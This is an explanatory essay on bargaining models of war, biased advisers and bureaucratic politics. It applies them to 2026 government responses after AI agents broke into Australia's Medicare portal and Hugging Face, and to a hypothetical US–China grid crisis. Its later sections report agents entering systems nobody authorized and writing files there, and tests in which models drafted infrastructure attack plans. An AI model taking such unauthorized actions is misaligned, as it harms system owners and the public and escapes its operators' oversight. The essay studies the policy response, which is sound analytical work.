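Suppose that A's chance of winning depends on B's defences, which are weak or strong with equal probability. B knows which they are, but A's leader does not. Each side's cost of war is 0.1.

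| B's defences | A's chance of winning | Largest demand B accepts | What A expects from a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Strong | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If A's intelligence agency finds out and reports honestly, the leader demands 0.8 or 0.5 as appropriate. B always accepts, and A gets 0.65 on average.

If the agency instead always reports good odds, a leader who knows this learns nothing from the report and still thinks the two cases equally likely. Demanding 0.5 gives him 0.5 for certain. If he demands 0.8, B accepts half the time and fights the other half, which gives him 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 on average. He therefore demands 0.8, and war follows half the time.

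This leader knows the report is worthless and takes a calculated risk. He would make the safe demand if he thought the odds were less than 40 percent likely to be good.

Only A loses from the bad reporting. B gets 0.2 when its defences are weak and 0.5 when they are strong, whether or not A's agency is honest. B could try to prevent the war by telling A that its defences are strong, but it would want A to believe this even if they were weak, so A has no reason to trust it.

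### Why an agency would exaggerate

In the model in Davis (2021), *War as an Internal Information Problem*, an agency sends false reports because it values victory more than the leader does. If the agency in the example values victory at *v* instead of 1, then when the odds are poor it expects 0.4*v* − 0.1 from a war and 0.5 from the deal its leader would get with an honest report. It prefers the war if *v* is above 1.5. An agency that values victory at 2 therefore exaggerates the odds, while a mildly biased one that values it at 1.4 reports them honestly.

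An agency that cares less than the leader about winning also reports honestly, because in this game an honest report always leads to a peaceful deal. If it understated A's odds of winning for some other reason, A would settle for too little, but there would be no war.

In Davis's own version, the agency learns A's strength, which is high, medium or low. A's leader knows B's strength but not his own, while B knows both. Davis calls this assumption implausible and says he makes it to show that a leader's ignorance of his own side is enough to cause a war. The mathematics is the same if the unknown is B's strength, which B would naturally know.

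Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. If B's strength is 3, then strengths of 7 (high), 2 (medium) and 0 (low) give A chances of 0.7, 0.4 and 0. When A has no chance, even an agency eager for victory wants to avoid a war, so it reports low strength honestly. When A's strength is medium, an honest report would lead to a demand of 0.5 and a peaceful deal, which the agency likes less than fighting. It therefore reports high strength whether A's strength is medium or high, and A's leader learns only that it is not low.

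With the three levels equally likely and costs of 0.1, the results are as follows.

| What the leader has to go on | His demand | A's average result | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency | 0.8 | 0.33 | 2 in 3 |
| An agency that wants to fight | 0.8, or 0.1 after a report of low strength | 0.40 | 1 in 3 |
| An honest agency | 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.47 | None |

The biased agency in the middle row causes wars that an honest one would prevent, but it also halves the risk that the leader would run without any agency. Davis proves the comparison between the last two rows in general. With a sufficiently biased agency, war happens with positive probability, and with an unbiased one there is an equilibrium that is always peaceful. The first result needs a second condition, that the leader finds the high demand worth the risk. If *h* is the chance that his strength is high once low strength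 is ruled out, and the two remaining chances of winning are *p*H and *p*M, he takes the risk when

*h* > 2*c* / (*p*H − *p*M + 2*c*)

In the example this is again 0.4. He is less likely to gamble when the war is more costly or the difference between the two cases is smaller.

Davis offers the first Trump administration as a speculative example. Many senior advisers disagreed with the president about foreign policy, and one reportedly took papers off his desk to keep him from leaving trade deals. Davis suggests that a president in that position might sensibly disregard his advisers. His model only partly supports this, because the leader who ignores the agency in the table gets 0.33 instead of 0.40. A leader can ignore advisers without loss only if they would mislead him in every case, as in the example with two levels.

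Davis labelled the draft "extremely preliminary" and lists it on his CV only as a working paper. (As printed, his first proposition says that A's leader has complete information, but the argument requires it to be B's leader.) A second model, in Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem*, drops the information problem and looks at who inside a country gains from war. Military contractors may profit while conscripts bear the costs. This can lead to war only if moving money between such groups is costly, because otherwise the government could take the better peaceful deal and pay off those who had hoped to profit from war.

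### Would another way of bargaining avoid the war?

The leader in the example goes to war partly because the game allows only a single, final demand. In a real crisis, B might make a counteroffer, or a mediator might propose a division. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold under any bargaining procedure. They assume that every crisis ends in a settlement or a war, and that agreements are voluntary, so a state can always refuse a settlement worse than what it expects from fighting.

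The main tool is the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, there is a simpler game with the same outcomes in which each side just reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no game of this kind always ends in peace, no procedure does.

If some procedure always ended in peace, B would have to expect the same share whatever its strength, which is private information. Otherwise a weak B that expected less would act like a strong one, since doing so would carry no risk of war. That share would also have to be large enough to satisfy B when it is strong.

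In the example, a strong B expects 0.5 from a war, and an uninformed A expects 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. These add up to 0.95, so the total of 1 is just enough to satisfy both. Both would accept an arbitrator's offer of 0.48 to A and 0.52 to B. The war in the example therefore depends on the take-it-or-leave-it procedure.

If each side's cost of war is 0.05 instead, a strong B expects 0.55 from war and A expects 0.50. These add up to 1.05, more than the good is worth, so every procedure with voluntary agreements carries some risk of war.

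| Both sides' costs of war, added together | Take-it-or-leave-it demand | Best possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Some risk of war | Some risk of war |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Some risk of war | Always peaceful |
| 0.30 or more | Always peaceful | Always peaceful |

Fey and Ramsay find the same gap in a 2003 model by Reed, where A's chance of winning can take any value in a range. The take-it-or-leave-it game is always peaceful only when costs are at least twice as high as the best procedure requires. Fey and Ramsay add that a third state could close the gap with a subsidy. If each side's costs are 0.05, a payment of 0.05 would be enough to satisfy both.

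In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) state without qualification that no procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. In Fey and Ramsay's framework, this holds only if war would do little enough damage to the two sides.

Even when a peaceful procedure exists, a leader of A who could choose the procedure would keep the ultimatum, because the risky demand gives A 0.55 and the arbitrator gives it only 0.48. Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, find that this holds in general. They also find that every equilibrium outcome of a complex negotiation matches that of some take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same risk of war and the same division. The arbitrator's division, for instance, matches a demand of 0.48, which B would always accept. The ultimatum game is therefore less arbitrary than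 it looks, although it still matters who chooses the offer.

Another worry about the ultimatum game is that A cannot go back on its demand. If B accepts 0.8 at once, A might decide that it should have asked for more. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, let the proposer withdraw an offer after the other side accepts it, and find that this does not lead to larger demands. Other results depend more on the procedure. In *Decentralised information transmission in the shadow of conflict* (2023), a state cannot convey anything by spending money on a signal if its opponent can freely adjust its response. The article contrasts this with an opponent that can choose from only a few offers.

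It also matters what A is unsure about. If A knows its chance of winning but not B's cost of fighting, a procedure exists that always avoids war. The arbitrator can divide the good in proportion to the known odds, which leaves both sides better off than a war would, whatever their costs. But if a side's cost might be close to zero, every procedure that guarantees peace in this case has to ignore how willing each side is to fight, so a more determined state can do better than a less determined one only if there is some risk of war.

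This suggests that, in a divided government, bad reports about military strength are harder to overcome through bargaining than bad reports about an opponent's resolve. In Schub's account, the defence department mostly covers military strength and diplomats mostly cover resolve. If he is right, slanted reporting from the Pentagon would be more dangerous than slanted reporting from diplomats. However, this inference comes from models that treat each state as a single actor, and arbitrators whom both sides accept are rare in a crisis.

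### Choosing an adviser

The leader in Davis's model is stuck with his agency. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, asks whom a leader would pick if he knew how the choice would affect the next crisis. He presents the model as an answer to Bendor and Hammond's question of why a president would bargain with people he can dismiss. The moves come in this order:

1. The leader appoints a senior official, choosing how hawkish or dovish she is and how likely she is to criticize him in public.
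2. A foreign government sees the appointment and decides whether to challenge the leader's country.
3. The official learns whether fighting is in the national interest and privately advises the leader, who has only a rough idea of his own.
4. The leader fights or concedes.
5. The official stays or resigns in protest.
6. The voters keep the leader or replace him.

The leader belongs to a Hawk party or a Dove party, but voters do not know whether he is a moderate or an extremist. A moderate wants to fight only when it is in the national interest. An extreme Dove always wants to concede, and an extreme Hawk always wants to fight. The leader wants to get his preferred policy, avoid being challenged, and stay in office.

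Malis first considers the case where everybody knows that the leader is a moderate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting back is right in half of all challenges and that the leader's own judgement is correct 70 percent of the time. He appoints a hawk who always advises fighting when it is right and also advises it 40 percent of the time when it is wrong. She advises fighting against his own judgement and is right in 15 percent of all challenges (0.5 × 0.3), and does so and is wrong in 14 percent (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4). He follows her advice because in these disagreements she is slightly more often right than wrong.

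The value that the foreign government places on the disputed issue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the government loses 1 if the leader fights. It therefore challenges only if that value is higher than the probability that he will fight.

| | Unbiased official | Hawkish official |
|---|---|---|
| Leader fights if challenged | 50% | 70% |
| He chooses wrongly if challenged | 0% | 20% |
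| Foreign government challenges | 50% | 30% |
| Overall chance of fighting | 25% | 21% |

The hawk gives worse advice than the unbiased official, but with her in office there are fewer challenges and slightly fewer fights. A leader would prefer her if a challenge harms him more than 0.3 times as much as a wrong decision does. In Davis's model a bias towards war is only harmful, because B responds only to A's demand, whereas here the foreign government responds to the appointment itself.

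This works only if the leader will listen to the hawk in a crisis. If his own judgement were right 80 percent of the time, the weights above would be 0.10 and 0.16, and he would overrule her whenever they disagreed, as the foreign government would expect. Malis concludes that more experienced leaders have less use for biased advisers.

When voters do not know what kind of leader they have, the official's threat to resign gives her a second source of influence. Resigning ends her chance to influence later decisions, but Malis argues that she gives up less by leaving a leader who ignores advice, so voters can learn about the leader from her departure. He contrasts two American defence secretaries. William Perry considered resigning over the expansion of NATO but stayed because President Clinton had heard him out. James Mattis resigned in 2018 after President Trump refused to reconsider withdrawing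 troops from Syria.

The threat of protest mainly affects extreme leaders. Suppose that three-quarters of Dove leaders are moderates and that an extreme Dove values re-election 1.25 times as much as getting his way on policy. If the official is certain to protest when he ignores her, he has a 75 percent chance of following her advice to fight. If the chance that she would protest is only 10 percent, he has a 10 percent chance of following it. Her protest plays the same role as the political trouble *c* in the override game, but Malis derives its effect from what voters can infer.

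He compares each kind of appointee with an unbiased and fully loyal one.

| Leader and appointee | Deterring challenges | Decisions that serve the national interest | Voters' ability to spot extremists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove leader, hawkish appointee | Better | Worse | Better |
| Dove leader, independent appointee | Better | Better | Worse |
| Hawk leader, hawkish appointee | Better | Worse | Worse |
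| Hawk leader, independent appointee | Worse | Better | Worse |

No type of appointee is better on every measure. An independent appointee makes an extreme Dove behave more like a moderate, which discourages challenges but also makes it harder for voters to tell the two apart, hurting a moderate who wants to be re-elected. Under an extreme Hawk, an independent appointee weakens deterrence by making the leader less ready to fight. Malis finds that leaders of either party choose hawkish officials if they care enough about deterrence, that neither ever chooses an official biased towards peace, and that Doves are more willing than Hawks to appoint independent officials.

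The American record fits this fairly well. Between 1947 and 2024, Democratic presidents had a Republican defence secretary for 17 of their 37 years in office, while Republican presidents never appointed a Democrat to the post in their 40 years. Malis also compared defence ministers in 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Dove leaders had a minister from a more hawkish party in 24 percent of the years, while Hawk leaders had one from a more dovish party in 9 percent. Ministers without a party served Dove leaders in 19 percent of the years and Hawk leaders in 6 percent. Both kinds of leader relied more on their own party when they faced re-election within two years.

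Given the 9 percent, "never" is too strong, at least if a minister's party is a fair guide to her views. The model also leaves out coalition bargaining, through which many of these ministers got their posts, although the pattern holds when Malis separates presidential from parliamentary systems. He does not test whether hawkish appointees deter anyone. A simple comparison would mislead, because a leader who expects trouble may both appoint a hawk and face more challenges.

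Party affiliation is also a poor guide to loyalty. Robert McNamara was a registered Republican in a Democratic administration, but by one account he called his memos "draft recommendations" and rewrote them after the president had decided, so that no disagreement would appear on paper. Researchers who study advice through written records have to allow for this practice.

### When both governments are divided

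Davis and Malis each look inside one government and treat the other as a single actor. The example with weak and strong defences shows how much it can matter to treat the other government this way. Malis also gives his leader only one appointee, which he lists as a simplification.

Suppose that B's leader also relies on an agency that always brings him good news, so neither leader knows whether B's defences are weak or strong. If both leaders discount the reports, both put A's average chance of winning at 0.55. A demands 0.65, which leaves B with 0.35. B expects the same from a war (0.45 − 0.1), so it accepts and there is no war. A gets 0.65, the same as it would get on average with an honest agency. The war in the original example happened because B's leader knew more than A's, so making B's government worse informed prevents it.

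If both leaders believe their agencies, the result is much worse because they fight every time. A's leader thinks he has a 0.7 chance of winning and expects 0.6 from a war. B's leader thinks A has a 0.4 chance and expects 0.5 for himself. Together they want at least 1.1 of a good worth 1, so no division satisfies both. A model with one divided government cannot show which case is closer to a real crisis, because that depends on how well each leader understands his own officials.

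In Sekeris's (2010) model, two rival states may arm and then fight out of mutual suspicion, and neither can credibly promise not to. Either state may be able to make that promise credible by giving the decision to arm and the decision to fight to different people. Sekeris reports that between 1975 and 2001 international conflict was more likely in countries where the head of state or the defence minister was a military officer. That is consistent with his argument, but a country that expects a war may also be more likely to put an officer in charge.

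## How governments responded to AI agents' break-ins in 2026

In Davis's and Malis's models, an official of the leader's own government knows something the leader does not. In 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into systems that nobody had authorized them to enter. Sometimes the first people to know were outside the government. The Australian government learned of one break-in only when the company that ran the agent emailed it, 84 days after the event.

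That company was OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In July its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know this until a week later. These events were mild compared with the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. No government threatened force, and the leaders had weeks to respond. But Allison's models can still be used to ask whether an existing procedure produced the response, whether the leader chose it, whether officials disagreed about goals or beliefs, and who held the information.

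### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Canberra), OpenAI was testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, the task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It accessed non-public files, including internal file names and settings, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

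Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the break-in. OpenAI found it in August, during a review begun after the Hugging Face attack. The government's internal response to OpenAI's email is unusually well documented because a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. The table is based on the description of those documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and takes the date of discovery from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*.

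| Date | Who learned of the break-in | Days since it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | OpenAI | 54 |
| 10 September | Nobody new (the email reaches a public mailbox at Services Australia) | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | 85 |
| 15 September | The Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 93 |
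| 24 September | The public | 98 |

Nobody knew for the first 54 of the 98 days, and only OpenAI knew for the next 30. OpenAI attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Australian agencies then had the news for nine days, and the prime minister's office had it for five more before he announced it. Allison's models were built to explain what happens inside a government, so they can explain at most 14 of the 98 days.

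The nine days look like a textbook case for Model II. The mailbox was for members of the public to report security weaknesses, and OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", although it also described what the agent had reached. The staff treated the email as a report of a possible weakness and spent the 14th and 15th confirming that the weakness existed, when the more urgent news was that the agent had already used it. The label "mobile" on the Soviet missiles had a similar effect on the Air Force's planners in 1962.

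But the written routine does not quite predict what the staff did. The documents mention a "daily sweep" of the mailbox. The email arrived at 2:42 on Thursday morning, and the team found it at 2:12 on Friday afternoon, about 35 and a half hours later. If staff swept the mailbox at the same time every day, no email would wait more than 24 hours. Either Thursday's sweep missed the email or didn't take place, or the sweeps were less regular than the name suggests.

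The agency's past record would have been a worse guide to how quickly it would report the break-in. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the information commissioner over seven years. The agency reported 117 of them (71 percent) at least 50 days after learning of them. Allison's forecast that an organization will do tomorrow what it did yesterday suggests another wait of weeks, but the agency told the Signals Directorate four days after its staff read the email. The comparison is imperfect because reporting lost personal data to a regulator is a different duty from reporting a break-in to a cyber agency.

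### What Canberra decided

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He set up a taskforce to review it urgently, and the Signals Directorate helped with a forensic investigation. He also wanted to know why government systems had missed the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

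On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the review. It promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, including on companies that fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". It plans to bring the legislation to parliament in 2027.

The Medicare incident cannot explain why Australia decided to legislate on AI, though it may explain some of what the government now wants in the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that Albanese had already committed his party in July to legislating national AI standards. He gave his main speech on the subject, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese 2026), on 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email. The agent had already been in the portal by then, but nobody in the government knew.

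The best evidence that ministers chose part of that content themselves is that Albanese's wording was stronger than Recommendation 3's. Under the recommendation, the government would *consider* making companies report misaligned behaviour and agents' cyber incidents within a set time, whereas Albanese said that companies would have to report. This was not a hard choice, since according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry in October that they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that notifying the government was voluntary for now.

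There is little public sign that officials disagreed. Albanese and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, both described the situation as unacceptable and its effects as minor. Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in September, and also called the situation "utterly unacceptable". Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" in September and said in November that its direct implications were minor. Australian ministers are supposed to defend cabinet decisions in public whatever they argued in private, so their public agreement is weak evidence about their private discussions.

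The ministers spoke about different things. Marles praised the agencies that oversee cybersecurity, including the Signals Directorate, which is in his own portfolio. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, talked about criminal law. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. This fits Schub's finding that advisers' offices shape what they talk about, but the same pattern would appear if the three had divided up the topics beforehand.

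The government's handling of the possible crime is more puzzling. In September it said that the taskforce would consider whether anyone had broken the law and whether to refer the matter to the police. In November the Federal Police said that they had received no formal report and had not started an investigation. Waiting for a formal report is a police routine, but the public record does not show whether somebody in the government decided not to send one or neglected to.

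### How little a fitting story proves

At least three explanations fit the nine days it took the news to reach the prime minister's office. In the first, the email went into the wrong queue and was handled at that queue's pace. In the second, the government acted as a single rational actor and sensibly checked a stranger's claim before telling the prime minister. In the third, officials with different interests in how the news came out held it back. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready, though they may have started to worry only after the prime minister's office knew.

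Fitting the facts is a low bar, and Bayes's rule shows how low. For two models A and B,

odds on A afterwards = odds on A before × (probability of the act if A is right) / (probability of the act if B is right)

Suppose a delay like this has a probability of 0.7 under the model of routines and 0.6 under the model of a careful single actor. These numbers are invented, and both are on the high side. If an analyst starts with even odds, the odds become 7 to 6, and the probability that the first model is right rises from 50 to 54 percent. If the delay has a probability of 0.5 under the third explanation and all three start out equally likely, their probabilities become 39, 33 and 28 percent.

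Adding details to an account supports a model only if the rival model makes those details less likely. The nine-day delay included a weekend, which a good account would mention. If each model gives that detail a one in ten chance, the probabilities fall to 0.07 and 0.06, and the answer is still 54 percent.

| | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Chance that A is right, from even odds |
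|---|---|---|---|
| Both models fit the act | 0.7 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Both also fit an extra detail | 0.07 | 0.06 | 54% |
| B would have fitted almost anything | 0.7 | 0.2 | 78% |
| Only A expects the evidence | 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% |

Adding cases strengthens the evidence only slowly. If every act favours A by 7 to 6 and the acts are independent, it takes 15 of them to bring A above 90 percent. But the government responses of 2026 were far from independent, since governments were all reacting to the same few companies and much the same news.

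The third row covers models that are too flexible. An analyst who already knows what a government did tends to give that act a high probability under whichever model she is using, without asking what else the model would have allowed. Suppose the bargaining model would fit equally well whether the prime minister's office heard about the break-in on the first day, the third, the ninth, after a month, or never. Each possibility then has a probability of only 0.2, and the evidence favors any model that made a definite prediction and got it right. Allison's Model III has this weakness because he never stated the rule that turns officials' positions into policy.

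Checking the order of events is often easier than any of this. If an incident caused a government's response, the probability that the response began before the government knew about the incident is near zero, however well the rest of the story fits. The date of Albanese's speech is therefore better evidence than the wording of all his later press conferences.

### Washington

In the United States, no law required OpenAI to disclose break-ins by its agents. After the Hugging Face attack, House members Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer (Fortune, 7 September 2026).

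The European Union has such a rule. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the worst within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about agents that hijacked a German wiki. This may be the clearest example of a standing procedure producing an official act in 2026, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. If a 15-day limit had applied in Australia from the day OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in, the email would have come about two weeks sooner, but the limit would not have shortened the 54 days in which nobody knew about the break-in.

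Investigators in Washington used powers they already had. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, the attack did not cause the investigation, just as the Medicare break-in did not cause Australia's decision to legislate. It is unclear whether FTC staff began the investigation as routine work or the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked for it.

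President Trump responded first by meeting the heads of AI companies on 29 September, when they signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal and external reviews of their work. He called it "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists Ferguson among its members, along with the head of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

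Of the responses in 2026, this one looks most like a leader's personal choice. Trump picked the name, the chief and the members, and compared the force to the Space Force he had created in his first term. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that Trump had insisted on keeping the United States ahead in AI. No known procedure required any of this, and it is not obvious that bargaining with the departments would have put an intelligence chief in charge. Without the drafts, though, we cannot rule out that somebody else proposed him.

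The substance of policy changed much less than the organization of government. Trump had resisted tighter regulation before the break-ins, and he responded to them with a voluntary accord. This fits the organizational model's rule that "the prediction of t + 1 is t" well. But a president whose goals and beliefs had not changed would also have acted as before. If both accounts give the outcome a probability of 0.8, observing it does not change the odds between them.

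Trump's advisers disagreed in public. In September Clayton rejected calls to pause AI development because other countries would carry on. David Sacks, who held the AI job before him and still advises the president, supported the idea of a slowdown and told AI leaders on social media to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". The two statements are closer than they sound, because Clayton was talking about what the country should do and Sacks about what companies may do without asking the government.

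Clayton's argument appears to rest on his beliefs about risk. He told the *Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he puts the risk of a disaster at 4 percent if the United States stays ahead, 6 percent if it slows down alone, and 2 percent if China slows down too. An official who only wants the lowest risk would oppose a unilateral pause but support a joint one, while an official who values being first for its own sake might oppose both. The two officials' public statements would be identical until China offered to slow down too.

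Clayton's position may come from his office, since an intelligence chief can be expected to worry about foreign rivals, or Trump may have chosen him because he already agreed. Clayton was sworn in only on 3 August, after a career as a corporate lawyer, financial regulator and prosecutor. Something he wrote about AI as a prosecutor would help to separate the two explanations.

The force's structure may matter more than its chief's opinions. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so the report is due around the start of February 2027. Whoever drafts it will decide which options Trump sees side by side. If intelligence officials compare the options on safety rules and send him only their favorite, he may never see the one the FTC would have recommended.

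### Washington and Beijing

The third response involved the United States and China. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported the American name for the dialogue as "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

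Each model easily explains the channel. In the unitary-actor model, two states that fear an accident set up a channel because both gain from being able to explain an accident to each other. In the organizational model, two bureaucracies set one up because staff need something for their leaders to announce at a summit and hotlines are familiar. (Washington and Moscow agreed on one in 1963, after the missile crisis.) In the bargaining model, officials who wanted limits on AI settled for a channel because colleagues who cared more about winning the race could accept it.

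We cannot choose between these explanations from the announcements, which leave out who proposed the channel, whether Trump or Xi took a personal interest, and whether anyone in either government objected. The difference over the name could reflect a policy dispute, a translation habit, or courtesy to a president who likes the phrase. We also cannot tell whether any information will pass through the channel. In both the Medicare and the Hugging Face cases, the company that ran the agents learned of the break-in late, so a government that wanted to warn the other side might have nothing to tell it for weeks.

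The channel's first real test would be an incident in which an agent run by a company in one country reached a system in the other. How long the company's government took to learn of the incident after the company discovered it, and then to notify the other government, would show far more than the summit statements. Until then, the most useful facts would be whether the exchange took place on time and which departments sent people.

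### Records that would separate the models

For most of these acts, an analyst would need drafts and internal messages from before the announcement to tell the models apart. The table lists what the analyst would hope to find in them.

| Act | Record | Sign of a routine | Sign of a leader's choice | Sign of a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's plan for a regulator | Departments' drafts from before 10 September, and the full review | The same proposals, already in a department's draft | An instruction from Albanese that goes beyond his officials' advice | Agencies giving up one power to gain another |
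| The White House accord | Successive drafts, and the options that staff gave Trump | Text copied from commitments the companies had already made | Trump turning down a binding version | A clause that disappears in return for a department's support |
| The Super Intelligence Force | Earlier lists of chiefs and members | The lead going to an office that already handled AI | Trump overriding his staff's candidate | Seats for departments that had objected |
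| The US–China incident channel | Instructions to the negotiators | Text reused from an older agreement | Trump or Xi asking for a channel before staff proposed one | One department accepting the channel in return for something else |

A single record of this kind can be stronger evidence than a long list of acts that fit a theory. The probability that a department's draft from the spring already contained the regulator might be 0.8 if the government drew on existing plans, and perhaps 0.1 if Albanese thought of the regulator after the break-in. These figures match the last row of the earlier table, and such a draft would raise the probability of the existing-plans account from 50 to 89 percent.

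Explaining Australia's nine-day delay requires a different record, the agency's written rules for passing reports upwards as they stood on 10 September. If the rules told staff to confirm a weakness before telling anyone else, the delay until the 15th followed from them. The next four days need a separate explanation, because the Signals Directorate already knew but the prime minister's office did not.

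Australia is also the only one of these countries where such records are likely to become public soon. A senator's request led to the release of the emails within about two months of the announcement. The full review remains unpublished, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. In the United States, a president's papers generally stay closed for at least five years after he leaves office. China rarely publishes internal papers about recent decisions.

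A better way to test Model II is to read an organization's routines before the event. On 22 June, four days after the agent entered the Medicare portal and eleven weeks before the government heard of it, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was urging organizations to test their incident response plans and to assume that breaches would happen. The review has since asked the agencies responsible for Australia's national crisis plans to work out how AI affects the hazards those plans cover, and to propose changes by the end of 2026. An analyst who obtained the revised plans could write down, before the next break-in, which office should hear of it first and how many hours the news should take to reach the prime minister.

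## Predicting a crisis between states over AI

The Australian government learned who was behind the break-in at the Medicare portal when the company that ran the agent emailed it. A crisis between states could begin without the government knowing who was responsible. Suppose an American power company finds AI agents in the networks that control part of the electricity grid. The agents run on a model from a Chinese laboratory, and the company's engineers think they could start switching off substations in 48 hours. The president has to respond before then.

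The case is hypothetical, but Washington would have reason to suspect Beijing. Jones (2026) reports in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that court records describe a years-long campaign whose targets included the Department of Energy and power companies.

It is less certain that AI agents could cause a blackout. In October, Sabin (2026) warned in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that operators were running out of time. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that, in tests by the security company Frenos, three commercial models produced workable plans for attacking power or water systems in about 90 percent of attempts. But the tests used simulated systems, and the models sometimes assumed access they did not have. Frenos did not show that the models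 could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction.

### Evidence and options

The evidence about the agents would be scattered.

| Who | What they may know |
|---|---|
| The power company | What the agents have done in its networks |
| The Department of Energy | What happens to the power supply if parts of the grid disconnect |
| The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Whether other companies have reported similar break-ins |
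| The National Security Agency | What Chinese officials and engineers are telling one another |
| The companies whose computers run the agents | Who rented those computers |
| The Chinese laboratory | Whether it was running such agents, and what it told them to do |

The president has at least six options:

- have the power company disconnect the affected equipment and run it by hand where possible;
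- ask Beijing privately, perhaps through the incident channel announced in September;
- propose a joint effort to contain the agents;
- accuse China publicly and impose sanctions;
- attack the laboratory's computers;
- put American forces near Taiwan on alert.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise close to a crisis between states over AI. Players spent two hours acting as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, and power and water systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

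If China was responsible, the players said, this was an act of war, and the United States should act first to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a coalition against them. If the cause was AI agents that nobody controlled, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that the agents might have infected.

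### What a Chinese model proves

The president's best clue is that the agents run on a Chinese model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before he learned this he saw a 50 percent chance that Beijing had ordered the break-in. The chance of finding a Chinese model is 90 percent if Beijing ordered it, and still 60 percent if Beijing did not, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published it. The clue then raises the probability that Beijing ordered the break-in only from 50 to 60 percent.

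Recent attacks suggest that the second number should be high. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială* relays a Reuters report on one Chinese-speaking hacker whose AI agents broke into more than 100 commercial websites. He used tools associated with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and Claude Code, an American product. A state-aligned group and various other attackers have used ARTEX, a free program for automating break-ins, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

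An analyst who treated the model as a signature might set the second number at 0.1 instead, and would then report a 90 percent probability that Beijing was responsible. Whether the difference matters depends on the stakes. The table gives invented losses for two of the options.

| | Beijing ordered it | Beijing did not |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the equipment and ask privately | 40 | 0 |
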